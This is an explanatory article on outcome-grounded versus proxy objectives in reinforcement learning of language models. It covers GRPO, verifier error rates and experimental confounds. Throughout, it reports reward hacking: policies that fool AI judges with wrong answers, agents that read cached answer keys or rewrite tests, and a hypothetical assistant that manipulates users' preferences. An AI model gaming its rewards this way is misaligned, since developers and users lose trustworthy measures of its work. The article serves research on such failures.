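# Outcome-grounded and proxy objectives as experimental conditions in AI training

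## What an experiment changes when it compares two objectives

An objective is the quantity that developers train or instruct an AI system to increase. An outcome-grounded objective measures what happens when someone runs the system's output, tests it or compares it with events, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true. A proxy objective stands in for the developers' actual goal, and in most experiments on this subject it is a judgement of the output. That judgement may be a rating from a person who has read the output. It may also be a score from a learned reward model, which developers train on preferences between outputs, expressed by people or another AI, until it can score new ones. A third source is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade outputs. The line between outcome and judgement is harder to draw than these examples suggest.

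The worry behind the distinction is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) words it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and describes the mechanism in language models roughly as follows. Early in training, a high score and real quality go together. Further optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score comes to depend on surface features that had merely accompanied quality, such as length or an authoritative tone.

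If the weak point is the judgement, replacing it with facts should help, but this depends heavily on how accurately the facts are checked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a policy cannot fool a well-written test suite as it can a learned reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of scoring errors, found that this belief is widespread, but also found unit tests that accept wrong programs and answer checkers that reject right answers in an unexpected format.

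To test whether training on outcomes reduces Goodhart effects, an experimenter can train two copies of one model on different objectives and compare them. Each version of the experiment is called a condition. Replacing a reward based on judgements with one based on outcomes usually also changes the reward's error rate, its range of possible values, and how often it differs between two outputs. Any of these changes can affect what the model learns.

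### From a score to a change in the model

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards higher-scoring outputs. The model being trained is called the policy, and the program or model that scores its outputs is called the verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of training into four steps. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. The verifier scores each one. The algorithm restates each score relative to the others in the group. Then it adjusts the policy's parameters so that outputs with above-average scores become more probable and those with below-average scores less so. The most common algorithm of this kind is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its third step is a single line:

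A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the output's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the scores in its group. A is the output's advantage, which GRPO applies equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second trained model of comparable size to estimate the policy's expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean as that estimate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that this changes how the algorithm processes rewards and leaves the rest of PPO the same.

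Four outputs are enough to show what the formula does.

| Scores of the four outputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5025 | 0.0043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When all four scores are equal, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the group, even if one of the failed programs was a single character away from working.

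Such groups are common enough to matter. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on training a model to rate image quality, all the scores were equal in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%). *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups whose outputs are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. In the image-rating work, this eliminated the equal-score groups but required 1.87 times as many sampled outputs.

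In the last row of the table, a difference of one hundredth produces the same advantages as the difference between complete success and complete failure, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A verifier that always gives outputs different scores therefore always moves the policy, even if the differences are noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division also favours groups where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, since a small standard deviation makes the advantages large. For example, the lone success in the first row gets an advantage of 1.73, while each of the two successes in the second row gets 1.

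A reward is called sparse if it seldom distinguishes between outputs and dense if it often does. How sparse it is depends on the policy and the number of outputs sampled, as well as on the verifier. Suppose a policy solves a type of problem one time in twenty, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. A group of eight outputs then contains no solution 66% of the time. With 64 outputs per question, the number that *DeepSeekMath* used, this falls to 4%.

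### The goal, the reward and the evaluation score

It helps to distinguish the goal, the reward and the evaluation score. The goal is what the developers want, such as software that works. The reward is what the verifier gives during training, and the evaluation score is what the experimenter measures afterwards to judge the result. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward a verifier emits, and they add that even the intended reward involves a choice. For example, whether a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a success depends on whether the goal is right answers or valid reasoning.

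A Goodhart effect is a gap that opens between the reward and the goal. Experimenters can't measure the goal directly, so they look for a gap between the reward and an evaluation score they trust more. The most trusted score available in an experiment is its gold reward.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows such a gap clearly on school arithmetic problems. The policies were small, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward came from AI judges that saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. The judge's reward was a graded number between 0 and 1, while the gold reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% in 150 training steps, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With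 a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

These errors can be ordinary. In one accepted answer, the larger policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters scored the answer 0.82.

Wang also trained both policies on the gold reward itself as a control. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges is evidence against the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), which is no detectable gain. Its accuracy also stayed flat under the seven-billion-parameter judge over the same number of steps. Without the control, an experimenter could easily have attributed that result to Goodhart's law. The control does not explain the smaller policy's steep falls in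 accuracy under the weaker judges.

The choice of evaluation score can also bias a comparison. If the experimenter evaluates both conditions with the tests that served as the reward in one of them, a policy from that condition that has learned to pass bad tests will score very well. Separate tests, or fresh problems with a stricter check, at least reveal the gap between passing the training tests and solving the problems. Gupta and Joshi found that the same training method received different scores in different papers because the papers used different graders for evaluation. They ask researchers to report the evaluation grader separately from the verifier used in training.

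### Counting a verifier's mistakes

With a gold reward in hand, one can count how often a verifier is wrong. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards. A false negative is a right output that it refuses to reward. Take 100 outputs, of which 40 are right:

| | Rewarded | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 36 | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 (false positives) | 48 | 60 |
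| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The verifier accepts 36 of the 40 right outputs, a rate of 0.90, and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, a rate of 0.20. The difference between the two rates is J:

J = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

Statisticians call this number Youden's index, which Rad and colleagues trace to a 1950 paper. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0, the verifier is equally likely to accept right and wrong outputs, and below 0, it is more likely to accept wrong ones. In Rad and colleagues' theory, whether training helps or harms depends on the sign of J.

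J differs from accuracy. The verifier in the table gives the correct verdict on 84 of the 100 outputs. A verifier that rejected every output would still be correct on 60 of them, but its J would be 0, which better describes its usefulness for training. J doesn't distinguish between a verifier that accepts every right output and 30% of the wrong ones and a verifier that accepts 70% of the right outputs and none of the wrong ones, since both have a J of 0.70. J also doesn't measure the share of rewards that go to wrong outputs, which is a quarter in the table. On harder problems, where only 10 outputs in 100 are right, the same verifier would reward 9 right outputs and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of its rewards would be mistakes even though J is unchanged.

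J can also change during training, because it depends on the outputs as well as on the verifier. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold at the start of training so that it passed 80% of right answers. At that threshold, the three-billion-parameter judge also passed about 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, which puts J near 0.53. Between steps 101 and 150, it passed 86% of the wrong answers, although its parameters had not changed. J was then at most 0.14, even if the judge accepted every right answer. If an experimenter finds two verifiers equally accurate before training, the conditions therefore match at the start but may not match later.

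### Two differences and one result

A confound is a second difference between the conditions, besides the one being tested, that could also explain the result. When an experiment compares rewards based on outcomes with rewards based on judgements, the most common confound is probably how often the model is rewarded.

In a hypothetical coding experiment, outputs are sampled in groups of eight, on problems that the policy solves one time in twenty. In the first condition, a test suite gives a reward of 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. In the second, an AI judge reads the program and gives a reward anywhere from 0 to 1. At the start, about two thirds of the groups in the test-suite condition consist of eight zeros (ignoring any mistakes in the tests), and the policy learns nothing from them. The judge hardly ever gives eight identical scores. Of the first thousand groups, roughly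 340 update the policy in the test-suite condition, compared with nearly all of them in the judge condition.

If the judge-trained policy ends up ahead, that could mean that the judge's opinions carry useful information, or only that training on the tests had barely begun. If it ends up behind, writing programs that look good but do not run, that could mean that judgements are more prone to Goodhart effects than test outcomes are. It could also reflect the amount of optimisation, because Goodhart effects grow with optimisation and the judge-trained policy has undergone about three times as much. Training on a test suite with exploitable holes might have produced equally bad results after as many useful updates.

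Theoretical work by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) supports this suspicion. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, they proved that a policy learns slowly from a reward that barely separates its likely outputs, even if the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The proof covers plain optimisation of the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but their experiments on standard language models agree with it. In some of these experiments, training on a proxy reward worked better than training on the true reward it stood in for, because the proxy separated the outputs more. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that the proxy was closer to the goal.

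In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent to fix faults in existing software, using rewards from unit tests, a learned reward model, or the sum of both. The tests gave 0 or 1 and the reward model gave a continuous score, so the source of the reward and its density changed together. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked tasks, the agent trained on tests alone solved 51.8% and the agent trained on the combination solved 54.8%. The agent trained on the reward model alone improved faster at first but finished weaker. Shum and colleagues attribute the slow start under tests to sparse rewards and faults in the tests, and the weak finish under the reward model to its inaccuracies. Those explanations are plausible, but the design does not separate them. The two reward sources also differed less than they appear to, because Shum and colleagues had trained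 the reward model on attempts labelled by running tests.

They also tried a second reward model. It was about as good as the first at picking the best of several attempts, but worse at telling solved from unsolved attempts in general, and its scores were a poorer guide to the chance of success. The results on four further benchmarks, in percentages of tasks solved, depend heavily on which of the two represents "the learned reward model":

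| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| First reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Second reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Both comparisons use the same tests. The experiment shows no real difference between training on outcomes and training on the first reward model's scores, but training on outcomes does 8 to 15 points better than training on the second model's scores.

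Reward density can also change a result when the source of the reward stays the same. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same unit tests in both conditions. One condition gave reward only when the code passed every test, and the other gave reward in proportion to the fraction passed. In their main GRPO runs, the fractional reward was clearly ahead in the early stages. By the end of training, the policies solved 40.9% and 40.6% of the test problems on a single attempt, a difference too small to mean much. With another base model, the all-or-nothing reward finished ahead, 46.4% to 44.2%. If they had stopped the main runs early, they would have reported a clear advantage for the fractional reward, even though both rewards were based on the same test outcomes.

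## What makes an objective outcome-grounded

Shum and colleagues trained a reward model on test results, but it scored new attempts without running anything. It is unclear whether its scores count as outcomes or judgements. Unit tests raise a similar doubt because, although they run the code, someone has to decide what they test for.

Researchers seldom say exactly where they draw the line. Their arguments mostly rest on one or more of these criteria:

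- No model or person scores the output.
- The score depends on what the output causes when someone runs or uses it.
- The truth does not depend on the scorer.
- The policy cannot alter the measurement.

The table applies them to nine objectives. Lean, in the first row, is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

| Objective | No model or person scores it | Depends on what the output causes | Truth independent of the scorer | Policy cannot alter the measurement |
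|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof accepted by Lean | Yes | Yes, when the checker runs it | Yes, for the formal statement | Yes, if the policy did not write the statement |
| Unit tests written by people | Yes | Yes | Partly: the authors chose what to test | Only if the test files are out of reach |
| Unit tests written by a language model | Yes, at the time of scoring | Yes | Partly: a model chose what to test | Only if the test files are out of reach |
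| Match with an answer key | Yes | No | Yes, if the key records a fact | Yes, but the policy may be able to read the key |
| AI judge given the reference answer | No | No | Mostly: the judge still decides what matches | Doubtful: the output can sway the judge |
| Simulator | Yes | Yes, inside the simulation | Partly: the designers wrote its rules | Usually |
| Resolved forecast | Usually | No | Yes | Yes, unless the forecast affects the event |
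| Sensor reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the sensor is out of reach |
| User's click | Borderline: a person acts but gives no verdict | Yes | Partly: the click is a fact, its meaning is not | No: the policy can change what users want |

Every objective in the table fails at least one criterion or meets it only under certain conditions. Some criteria explain much more than others.

### Scoring without an opinion

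The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rewards that simple programs computed, without a person or model as judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward compared the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or ran code against test cases. The format reward checked only that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, so nonsense could also satisfy it. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. The language reward is a crude proxy for readability, even though no person or model judges the text.

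Human feedback can also be outcome-grounded. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts grounded rewards, which arise from the environment, with "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward, because the report measures a consequence of the recipe.

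The eater reports an event that the expert can only predict, even if the eater is being polite and the expert is right. An AI judge that reads a program and scores how correct it looks is also predicting, as is a human rater who reads a long answer without checking it. The presence of a person or model in the scoring is therefore a reason to check what is being judged, but outcome-grounded objectives are not defined by the absence of judges.

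### What the output causes

Silver and Sutton's contrast suggests that consequences are what matter, and this criterion works well for systems that act. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated customer-service desk whose reward comes from comparing the final state of a database with the state it should be in. An agent there can authenticate the customer, explain its plan and sign off with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed with an error. A judge who reads the transcript may well credit the agent, but the database comparison gives it no reward because the database contains no booking.

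The criterion works badly for objectives where the output is a statement. A forecast of next month's unemployment rate normally has no effect on unemployment, and writing 12 as the answer to a maths problem has no effect on anything. A strict reading would therefore exclude most training on maths problems, and it would exclude forecasts even though a forecast checked against the actual result is a very clear case of grounding. If anything, a forecast is better grounded when it has no effect on the event. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the term performativity for the opposite case, where a model changes the environment that supplies its data. Its example is a recommendation system that changes its users' behaviour. A policy whose forecasts moved markets could similarly earn its reward by making those forecasts come true.

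Simulators meet the criterion only for outcomes inside the simulation. Silver and Sutton count tensile strength in a materials simulator as a grounded signal. That seems fair if engineers have checked the simulator against real materials in the range that the policy explores. Outside that range, the policy learns to score well under equations that only approximate how real materials behave.

### Where the truth comes from

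Whether the truth is independent of the scorer matters more, but establishing this requires checking what the scoring program compares answers against. For example, *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes "outcome-supervised" reinforcement learning for AI judges. The judge compares two responses and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a gold label and 0 otherwise. This is the same procedure as marking a maths answer against a key, but the label records a preference between the responses.

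Whether an objective is outcome-grounded depends partly on the task. A label recording that somebody preferred response A is a real outcome for a judge trained to predict preferences, but an opinion of the output for a policy trained to write good responses.

Labels called "ground truth" can also come partly from a model or contain errors, and a program that compares outputs with them perfectly can still pass those errors on. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) ran systems in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. One set of reference scores rated the quality of code in 54 directories. Senior engineers had scored 15 of these, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the other 39, so agreement with the "ground truth" was mostly agreement with a model. In a separate set of contract reviews, software flipped some of the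 human reviewers' decisions while loading them, and the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules from the instructions to agree with a wrong label.

Lean has an unusually strong claim to independence because whether it accepts a proof does not depend on anyone's opinion. But Gupta and Joshi point out that acceptance shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. For example, someone translating a problem into Lean might mistakenly assume that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, and the proof would not solve the intended problem.

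This weakness is greater in test suites because they check only a limited number of examples of what the program should do. When a language model writes the tests, they depend on its judgment of what counts as correct, even though no model is involved when they run. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, most of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

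In the opposite arrangement, the correct answer is fixed and an AI judge uses it to score responses. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, only to recognise when an answer matches the reference, for example that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Scoring depends more on the model's judgment when the reference is a document. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), an AI judge scores answers using a source passage and a list of written criteria, while the policy receives only the question. The paper calls this judge a "document-grounded verifier". The passage supplies facts, but a language model still decides whether the answer fits them, and the paper reports no independent measurement of how often human graders would agree with the judge.

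### What the policy can reach

If a policy can change the measurement, the measurement's earlier accuracy does not matter. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests, tampering with logs and exploiting the camera angle among the ways agents obtain rewards without doing the task. The risk depends more on the set-up than on the kind of objective. For example, unit tests are at risk in a folder that the coding agent can edit, and moving the same tests to a separate machine protects them.

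An agent that reads the answer key can undermine a measurement as much as one that alters it. Some of Wahi's agents found cached answer keys in their environment and reached a pass rate of 100%, when their true capability was 68%. The keys were presumably still correct, but the score no longer measured whether the agents could do the work. A criterion that mentions only altering the measurement would miss this case.

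Rewarding real consequences can even increase the incentive to tamper. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant whose reward is its users' total reported satisfaction. The assistant could increase this reward by influencing users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action separately, a later change in users' preferences would not affect the rating of the action that caused it, so training would not favour such actions. On this criterion, human judgements of actions do better than the outcome. The paper has no experimental evidence for this argument, because school arithmetic offers few opportunities for manipulation, but the argument is still a reason not to assume that more grounding is safer in every respect.

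The cases suggest that independence of the truth is the most important criterion. An objective is outcome-grounded to the extent that something other than an opinion of the output determines its value. Access to the measurement determines whether this remains so once training begins. The other two criteria are useful signs that an objective is outcome-grounded.

### Two senses of "outcome"

Much of the literature uses the word "outcome" for something else, namely a score given once for the final result instead of separately for each step. This usage goes back to a comparison between outcome-based feedback, which concerns the final answer, and process-based feedback, which concerns each step of the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues believed theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction. When a score is given and what it rests on are separate matters, and all four combinations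 exist:

| | Rests on a fact | Rests on a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | Match with an answer key; test suite | Outcome reward model; an AI judge's overall grade |
| A score for each step | A program's check of each step | Process reward model; human ratings of steps |

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) falls in the lower left cell. The model builds solutions from basic operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks every step against these types. The feedback is dense and involves no prediction, but a step can have the right type and still be useless.

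Outcome reward models, in the upper right cell, are harder to classify. An outcome reward model is a language model that developers train to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. It is an outcome model in its timing, since it scores the finished solution. But its grounding is that of a judge, because its scores are predictions even though the labels it learns from are facts.

Uesato and colleagues found that such a model's predictions can differ considerably from the labels it was trained on. They trained one on grade-school maths problems, using only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with those labels 77% of the time, but they agreed 85% of the time with human annotators' labels for whether the reasoning so far was correct, which it had not been trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a language model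 than working out the final answer internally. They warn that the finding may not hold outside mathematics, where faulty steps may lead to a good result more often.

The difference affected which solutions Uesato and colleagues used for training. In one condition, they generated up to 96 solutions per problem and trained the policy on those with the right final answer. In another, they trained it on the solution that an outcome reward model scored highest. In both, they used an outcome reward model to select among the trained policy's answers at test time.

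| Selection of solutions for training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Highest score from the outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The estimates of faulty reasoning are noisy. One policy trained on final answers correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but its reasoning relied on the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". A check of only the final answer would give this solution full reward. The table supports outcome-grounded objectives if an experimenter classes the outcome reward model as an outcome, but counts against them if the experimenter classes it as a judge.

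Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI faced the same ambiguity in choosing a baseline for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with different labels. One series received a label for each step from a large process reward model, another received a single label per solution from that same model, and a third received a single label per solution from checking the final answer. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Step labels worked best, and single labels from the large model worked noticeably better than those from the answer check. The researchers attributed this second difference to the large model's ability to catch right answers with wrong reasoning.

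Lightman and colleagues used "outcome supervision" for both kinds of single label, the answer check and the large model's label. They wrote that it was unclear which was the more appropriate baseline. They called the answer check more explicitly outcome-based, but considered the large model's labels more relevant because in many other domains wrong reasoning leads to a right answer less often. Using the large model's labels is reasonable when comparing steps with final results, but in a comparison of facts with judgements it would put a judgement in the condition meant for facts.

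### Rewards that combine the two

Some rewards are part outcome-grounded and part proxy, and their formulas may not show which part the policy learns from. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning that a second model carries out. Its "executor-grounded" reward combines the second model's success with a learned reward model's score for the reasoning. The paper also considers replacing the learned reward model with an AI judge, and proves that a judge has no effect on the ranking of outputs in a group if it gives them all the same score.

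This follows from the way GRPO compares outputs with their group. Suppose that one of four outputs succeeds, and that the reward is success multiplied by the judge's score, which is 0.9 for every output. The rewards are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.9, so the advantages are the same as for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The policy therefore learns only from execution in this group, even though the reward includes the judge's score.

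Filtering can shift the balance in the same way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train on a mixture in which a judge scored 70% of the prompts and a right-or-wrong check scored 30%. It concludes that the real mixture is the one left after filtering. If, for example, a filter that removes groups of responses with equal scores kept all the judge-scored groups but only two fifths of the others, the intended ratio of 70 to 30 would become 70 to 12, and the judge would account for about 85% of training.

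### Source, errors and distance from the goal

People who agree on how to classify the cases can still disagree about whether the classification matters. The simplest position is that the source of the score decides how training turns out. DeepSeek gave this reason for using rules to train R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had observed that policies exploit them in large-scale training and because it wanted to avoid retraining them.

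Optimisation pushes a policy away from the data on which a learned reward model was trained. A rule avoids this problem because it isn't learned from data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, and the model's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For general requests, where no rule was available, DeepSeek used learned reward models in training R1, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

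DeepSeek's observation did not come from a controlled comparison, and a short controlled comparison provides contrary evidence. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy trained for 100 steps scored 76.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, when trained with an AI judge that had no reference answers, and 76.9% when trained with the answer key. But 100 steps is a small fraction of R1-Zero's training, so the two findings are compatible.

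Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. An error is random if it is unrelated to the features of the output, and systematic if it recurs whenever some feature is present. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. In their review, random errors mostly slowed learning, whereas exploitable errors could stop progress or destroy the policy's abilities.

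The source of a score may be a poor guide to whether a policy can exploit it, because both rule-based and learned scorers can have exploitable errors. One program for marking logic puzzles checked only the predicted labels, and policies learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule behind them. Another study tested two learned verifiers, and a policy exploited the one that writes out its assessment but not the one that only outputs a score.

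However, error structure depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A policy too weak to produce the trigger cannot exploit the error, so the same verifier could fall into different categories for different policies. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a model from one family, Qwen.

Others doubt that outcome-grounded objectives can be separated from proxies. Wang and colleagues argue that human ratings, AI judgements and programmatic checks all compress a complicated goal into a simple score, so they give the same score to outputs that differ in ways the developers care about. For example, a check of the final answer cannot distinguish a valid derivation from an invented one that ends in the same number. Maier and colleagues hold that it is practically impossible for any formal objective to fully capture a developer's intentions.

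Silver and Sutton suggest that in a general-purpose agent, a neural network could select and combine grounded signals to suit a user's request. "Improve my fitness" might become a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, which the user's feedback would then correct. Each signal is a measurement, but a learned model selects which ones make up the objective. A reply titled *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes that it is straightforward to make such agents follow human wishes.

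If every objective is a proxy, grounding has to be a matter of degree. A coding agent's work could be evaluated, from least to most grounded, by a judge who reads the program, a judge who also reads the test results, the tests themselves, or a month of use by customers. Quinn and colleagues built an intermediate case by repeatedly revising an AI judge's written instructions until its verdicts agreed better with the real results in a simulated environment. They then used the judge without giving it access to those results. It wrongly passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with generic instructions, a difference of three attempts. Overall agreement with the real results did not improve significantly. A little grounding may have reduced one kind of error, but the experiment is too small to be sure.

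It makes sense to define the experimental conditions by the source of the score, because the experimenter can fix the source before training starts. Errors in the score have to be measured on outputs that do not exist yet, and the distance between a score and the goal is partly a matter of opinion. It would still be a mistake to credit the source with an effect that comes from the errors, or from a mixture that filtering has changed.

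### What to report besides the label

The words "outcome", "grounded" and "verifiable" leave most of this open. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the verifier's identity, settings and error rates, and the cases above suggest several additions. An experimenter could state:

- what settles the score, and who or what recorded it, including any labels or tests that a model wrote;
- whether a program, a model or a person does the scoring, with its version and settings, and which parts of the output it receives;
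- whether the score comes at the end or at each step;
- what the policy can read, overwrite or influence, including users and the events it forecasts;
- the rates of false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and any features that the errors share;
- for a combined reward, how much of the training signal came from each source after filtering;
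- what an output could get wrong and still receive the full reward.

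## Theory of how reward errors steer training

When a verifier's mistakes are random, a short calculation shows how they affect training. Let truth be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and let FP and FN be the verifier's rates of false positives and false negatives. A wrong output receives a reward of 1 with probability FP and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is FP. A right output's average reward is 1 − FN. One formula covers both cases:

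average reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × truth

The quantity in brackets is J. The verifier in the earlier worked example accepted 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. On average it gives every output a reward of 0.2, plus another 0.7 if the output is right.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score, which removes the part that every output receives. Suppose that one of four outputs is right:

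| | Right output | Each wrong output | Group mean | Right, after subtraction | Wrong, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average under the verifier with J = 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.375 | +0.525 | −0.175 |

After the subtraction, the second row is exactly 0.7 times the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and shows that subtracting the group mean preserves the direction of the average update. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average update is therefore J times the update a perfect verifier would give.

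The calculation assumes that the chance of a reward error depends only on whether the output is right. If that chance also depends on the output's length, its format or the problem, the result may not hold.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues turned this into a theory of whole training runs. They reduce the policy to one number, the probability p that it writes a wrong solution to a given problem. In the simplest version, GRPO changes p at the rate

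−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. If J is above 0, wrong solutions die out. If it is 0, the policy only drifts by chance, and if it is below 0, wrong solutions take over. The rate is also zero when p is 1, because a policy that never writes a right solution gives the verifier nothing to reward correctly.

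They checked these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the test results at random at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Held-out problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
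| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The model still learned something from a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost almost all of its ability when trained with a verifier whose J was just below 0.

Rad and colleagues also predict that noise with a positive J changes the "rate, not fate" of training, so that a noisy run eventually reaches the same accuracy as a clean one. The experiment could not test this because it ended after 1,410 steps, while the runs were still improving. The prediction also assumes that there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but many developers add one. In the theory, the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A noisy verifier gives a weaker push than a perfect one, so the final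 policy produces more wrong solutions.

The two conditions with a J of 0.3 finished 1.4 points apart. The formula can explain a gap because it contains σ, which is small when the verifier rewards almost no outputs or almost all of them. If a policy solves each problem 12.8% of the time, a verifier that makes only false negatives would reward 4% of its outputs, for a J / σ of about 1.6. A verifier that makes only false positives would reward 74%, for a J / σ of about 0.7. A perfect verifier would give 3.0. The formula ranks the two conditions in the order they finished, but it assumes large groups. With the experiment's groups of eight, 73% of the false-negative verifier's groups would contain no reward, so its real advantage is smaller.

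Rad and colleagues explain the gap differently, but their explanation seems to be backwards. They cite a result about the end of training, where the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them, where t is training time. That result would favour the condition with only false positives, which did worse. In the formula, false negatives do less damage than false positives until the policy solves half of its attempts, after which they do more.

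A second comparison only partly fits the formula. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO training averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. False positives were again worse at equal J, but if the policy's success rate in training was also near one half, the formula predicts almost no difference. Two conditions with equal J are therefore not necessarily equivalent, even when all the errors are random.

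### Correcting for known error rates

If an experimenter knows the error rates, it is possible to undo their average effect on the reward. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The backward correction solves the formula above for truth:

corrected reward = (reward − FP) / J

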